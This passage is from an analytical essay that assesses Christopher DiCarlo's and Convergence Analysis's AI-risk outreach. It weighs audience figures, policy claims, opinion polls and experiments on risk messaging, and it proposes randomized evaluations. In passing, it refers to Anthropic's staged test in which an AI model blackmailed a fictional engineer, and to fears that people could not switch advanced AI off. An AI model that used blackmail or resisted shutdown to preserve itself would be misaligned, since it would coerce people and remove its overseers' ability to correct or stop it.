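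DiCarlo also adapted his request to his audience. *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025) appeared in *Research-Technology Management*, a journal for people who run industrial research. In it, DiCarlo argued that private companies were speeding towards AGI without enough oversight, and he urged technologists to bring moral reasoning into their work. Some of these readers can act on that advice directly, unlike the audience of a public lecture. But the advice is demanding, because DiCarlo attributes the race to competition, and an engineer who reasons well about ethics still works for a company under pressure to keep up with its rivals.

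Some of the hosts were sympathetic. Joel called his conversation with DiCarlo "essential listening". Keen was cooler and grouped him with "so many other self-styled ethicists". DiCarlo already knew the secular groups, as a lifetime member of Humanist Canada and an adviser to the Centre for Inquiry Canada. Their audiences may be less inclined to challenge him because he is one of their own, though they are used to hearing people question received ideas.

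DiCarlo presents himself as a moderate. He told Jacobsen that he was a realist, not a "doomsayer", and described a field ranging from the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees no serious danger, to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone. In Santa Barbara, DiCarlo was glad that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he thought things were not quite so dire. His position is useful for a public speaker, but falling between two well-known views doesn't make his estimate of the risk more likely to be right.

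### The pause letter

In 2023 DiCarlo signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, later became one of Convergence's main funders. It provided about $357,000 of the $800,000 that Convergence raised in 2024, to fund work on the concentration of power and a conference on AI's economic effects.

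DiCarlo explained on DataFramed that he had signed the letter as a message to the world and had not expected the companies to stop. On that view, the letter could succeed even if no laboratory paused. He told the story differently in Santa Barbara, saying that he and others had called for a break and development had accelerated instead.

Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different next steps. If the letter was meant to alert the public, more talks and podcasts are a sensible way to follow it. The companies' acceleration suggests that publicity alone will not slow them down and that campaigners need governments to act. DiCarlo connects publicity to government action by asking his listeners to vote, but he still needs enough of them to care more about AI than about other election issues.

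### What had changed by September 2025

In the Santa Barbara talk, DiCarlo said much more about money and infrastructure than he had before. He described the giant data centres that OpenAI and Meta were building in Texas and Louisiana, complained about a handful of "tech bros", and argued that the United States would have to work with China. His central proposal was still an international body, and he still cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, now alongside the Human Genome Project.

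He had also come to think that our best hope might be a survivable disaster that served as a warning. This is a bleak conclusion for an educator who gives lectures to persuade people before anything goes wrong.

The clearest change was on jobs. In his slides for the June webinar, DiCarlo warned that automation would hit low-skilled workers in particular, and cited evidence that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. In September he said white-collar workers would be hit first and nobody could foresee what the new jobs would be. He said there had better be a plan, perhaps a universal basic income. The slide may have been out of date, because Convergence was already working on the economics of AGI by then. When someone in the audience asked what their child should study, he recommended nursing or a trade such as plumbing or welding.

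## How many people the outreach reached and what it may have changed

Convergence Analysis seems to have published audience figures only for 2024, the year before *Building a God* came out. It counted over 184,000 views on TikTok, coverage in ten media outlets and educational platforms, and more than 200 newsletter subscriptions. It spent $40,000 on publicity for the book, about 4% of its $950,000 budget. Staff time on outreach probably cost more. Salaries and related costs came to $768,000 for a team of nine, or roughly $85,000 each, so one person working full time on outreach would have cost about twice as much as the publicity.

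The TikTok view count is the largest figure, but it is the weakest evidence of interest. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts playing, so someone who scrolls past four clips adds four views. Convergence once describes the total as "viewers", which would be accurate only if each person saw a single clip once. A newsletter subscription is better evidence of interest because people have to sign up. Even if every subscriber came from TikTok, Convergence gained only about one subscriber for every 900 views.

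The ten outlets include Politico, Forbes and CBS, and some of the coverage dates from early 2025. Convergence doesn't say which outlets ran a long interview and which ran a single quotation, or how many people saw the coverage. It attributes the book's early coverage to Forbes Books, which is a publishing business that licenses the magazine's name, so that coverage is less impressive than a feature in the magazine.

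### Policy claims are easier to check

Convergence says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how to comply with the AI Act, includes specific language from a Convergence report on model registries. Anyone can compare the two texts, but Convergence doesn't identify the passages, and it made the claim in March 2025, when the code was still a draft, and the final version came out that July. Even a close match would leave some doubt about whether the wording came from the report, because hundreds of other participants commented on the drafts and some may have asked for the same thing.

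Convergence's claim that its advice "directly informed" a proposed US rule is harder to accept as stated. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would make developers of powerful models report on their work. The bureau published the proposal in September 2024, and the registries report came out in October. Convergence may have advised the bureau earlier, or it may have commented on the proposal after it was published.

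Still, a sceptic could settle most of these questions in an afternoon by reading the documents, whereas no documents show whether the TikTok views changed anyone's mind.

### Readers of the book

Sales figures for *Building a God* don't seem to be public. The best substitute is data from Goodreads, where readers rate books. By April 2026, 27 people had rated the book there, averaging about 3.9 out of 5, and 334 had marked it as one they wanted to read. Most readers never rate a book, so more than 27 people must have read it, but these numbers are small for a book that had been out for over a year.

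Five of the 27 wrote reviews. One described herself as a beginner and found the book informative, which is what DiCarlo was aiming for. Another had seen it on a recommendation list from the consulting firm McKinsey and wanted more technical detail.

The reader who wrote the longest review had stopped using AI entirely, for fear that relying on it would weaken her reasoning. She doesn't say that the book was the reason, and she wrote on 31 January 2025 that she had stopped "about a month ago", which was before its release. The book may have strengthened a view she already held. She did conclude that the public must learn about the risks so that policymakers will pay attention, which is close to Convergence's own theory of change.

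### What the public already thinks

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that most of the world had no idea companies were racing to build AGI. Many people are already worried about AI, whether or not they know about the race. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from that year, all with randomly recruited participants. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. Roser also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival.

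People may not have thought about the danger before they were asked. The Quinnipiac question itself mentions a threat to human survival, and someone who has just heard of it could easily answer "somewhat concerned." That explanation is less likely for the 38% who were very concerned.

DiCarlo is probably right about how much the public knows. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew few facts about AI and automation. They were also widely pessimistic about jobs and wanted governments to act.

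People evidently don't need to understand AI to want it regulated, which is a problem for Convergence's argument that a lack of education limited public support for AI safety work. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too quickly.

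AI's low priority is a better explanation for the lack of political pressure. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, mental health and climate change as an important problem (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). AI may have moved up the list since then, but voters who want strict regulation can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

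### Did the book make people more worried?

Americans' worry about AI grew mostly before the book came out. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. It was 51% in 2024, the year before the book, and 52% in 2026.

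Other surveys show a recent change in attitudes, but the timing doesn't fit DiCarlo's book well. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI had improved for two years, including the year the book came out, before they cooled in 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Party politics is a much more likely cause of that gap than DiCarlo's book.

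There are many other possible causes. Wilkins (2026) reported in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* that familiarity with AI was growing along with hostility to it and its data centres. Both could have grown because people were encountering AI at work or seeing data centres built nearby, although the headline suggests that learning about AI turns people against it.

The outreach was also too small to show up in a national poll. One percentage point of American adults is more than 2.5 million people. If each of the 184,000 TikTok views had come from a different American adult, and all of those adults had changed their minds, the national figure would have moved by less than a tenth of a point.

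### Experiments on AI risk messages

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common objection to campaigners like DiCarlo, that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

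The existential headlines made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which would support the objection, but the third experiment did not replicate this result. Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines did not consistently distract people from immediate harms.

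DiCarlo can therefore include existential risk in his lecture without much fear of distracting listeners from the other nine harms. But the experiments don't support his view that it matters most. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of both about equally. The equal impact ratings are odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps people weren't picturing extinction when they answered.

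In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read seven or eight pages on the dangers of AI as part of a larger experiment. The text was closer to a book chapter than a headline, and it included an account of the staged blackmail test that DiCarlo describes in his lectures. Afterwards, the readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

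The evidence on loss of control, DiCarlo's main subject, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. For example, they asked afterward whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off, and someone could have become more worried but still hesitated to agree. The questions on safety testing also changed, so the result on society's overall prospects is the most reliable of the three.

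The closest match to the lectures is an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

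Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is encouraging for an educator like DiCarlo, but newcomers were a small minority of the audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

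Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and he had no comparison group. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. The second survey came straight after the talk, when people had just heard his best arguments and might have wanted to please him.

None of these experiments followed people for months, so the effects may have faded. A book could have a larger effect than a few headlines, because it has room to answer objections and readers spend hours with it. But people who choose a long book about AI risk, unlike participants who are given something to read, are probably already interested in the subject, so their views may change less. The effect of *All Thinks Considered* is even harder to guess, because a guest like Pinker could leave listeners less worried.

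Getting people to act is a different problem. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of messages drawn from 18 and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk ranked last of six themes. This supports DiCarlo's decision to say more about jobs in September 2025, and perhaps his use of the story about the caller who imitated his son.

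The test compared messages with one another and did not check whether anyone acted. Several members of the team also work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy. Even if the team is right, DiCarlo faces a further difficulty, because a public angry about jobs may demand retraining or unemployment benefits, and neither would stop a company from building a machine it can't control.

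### A bestseller with a simpler demand

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out eight months after DiCarlo's book and calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. It was on the *New York Times* bestseller list by the time of Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. It had 2,367 Goodreads ratings by about February 2026, according to the book site Margins. That is nearly 90 times as many as *Building a God* had two months later, though the two books' average ratings were almost identical, at about 4.1.

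The book's success doesn't by itself show that a stark message sells, because Yudkowsky was already famous among people who follow AI, and the book carried praise from Stephen Fry and the physicist Max Tegmark. Trippenbach and colleagues single out its central claim as the kind of message that most people will push away because it reminds them of their own death. The message could still have helped sales, since a book can become a bestseller while nearly everyone ignores it.

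One clear advantage of the simpler demand is that readers persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares know what to ask a politician for. DiCarlo's readers have to choose between an accord, a UN charter and a new regulator, or perhaps just boycott a company. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will probably reject a total halt and might well accept inspections. DiCarlo's book could be useful to such a reader if it reached them.

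### How Convergence could find out

Convergence could measure its effect without a large research budget. The easiest place to start is a course or webinar that it plans to run twice. It could randomly assign everyone who signs up to either the first or second session, and survey both groups before the first session, just after it and again three to six months later. The second group would attend only after the final survey, so its answers would show how much people's views were changing anyway because of the news.

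The effect of the course is the change among those who took it minus the change among those still waiting. Suppose the share who had contacted a politician about AI rose from 5% to 20% in the first group and from 5% to 10% in the second. The effect would be 15 percentage points minus 5, or 10. To detect a difference that size reliably, Convergence would need final answers from about 200 people in each group. If half dropped out, as at Harvard, it would have to start with 800 people in total, which probably means combining several webinars.

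The same method would work for the book. Convergence could offer free copies, pick winners at random and survey everyone who entered. It should compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never opened the book, because people who finish it are likely to have been more interested from the start. If half the winners read it and winners shifted three points more than losers on average, the effect on actual readers would be about six points.

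People's actions are better evidence than their stated intentions. Boffa and colleagues tracked signatures on real online petitions, and Convergence could do the same with a petition on model registries. Since general concern about AI is already high, Convergence should also ask people to rank AI against other election issues.

The survey should measure what people know separately from how worried they are. Questions could cover whether ChatGPT counts as AGI, what an AI model registry does, or whether the blackmail in Anthropic's test happened to a real engineer. DiCarlo's best argument for outreach is the public's right to know, so a student who finishes his course better informed and less afraid should count as a success.
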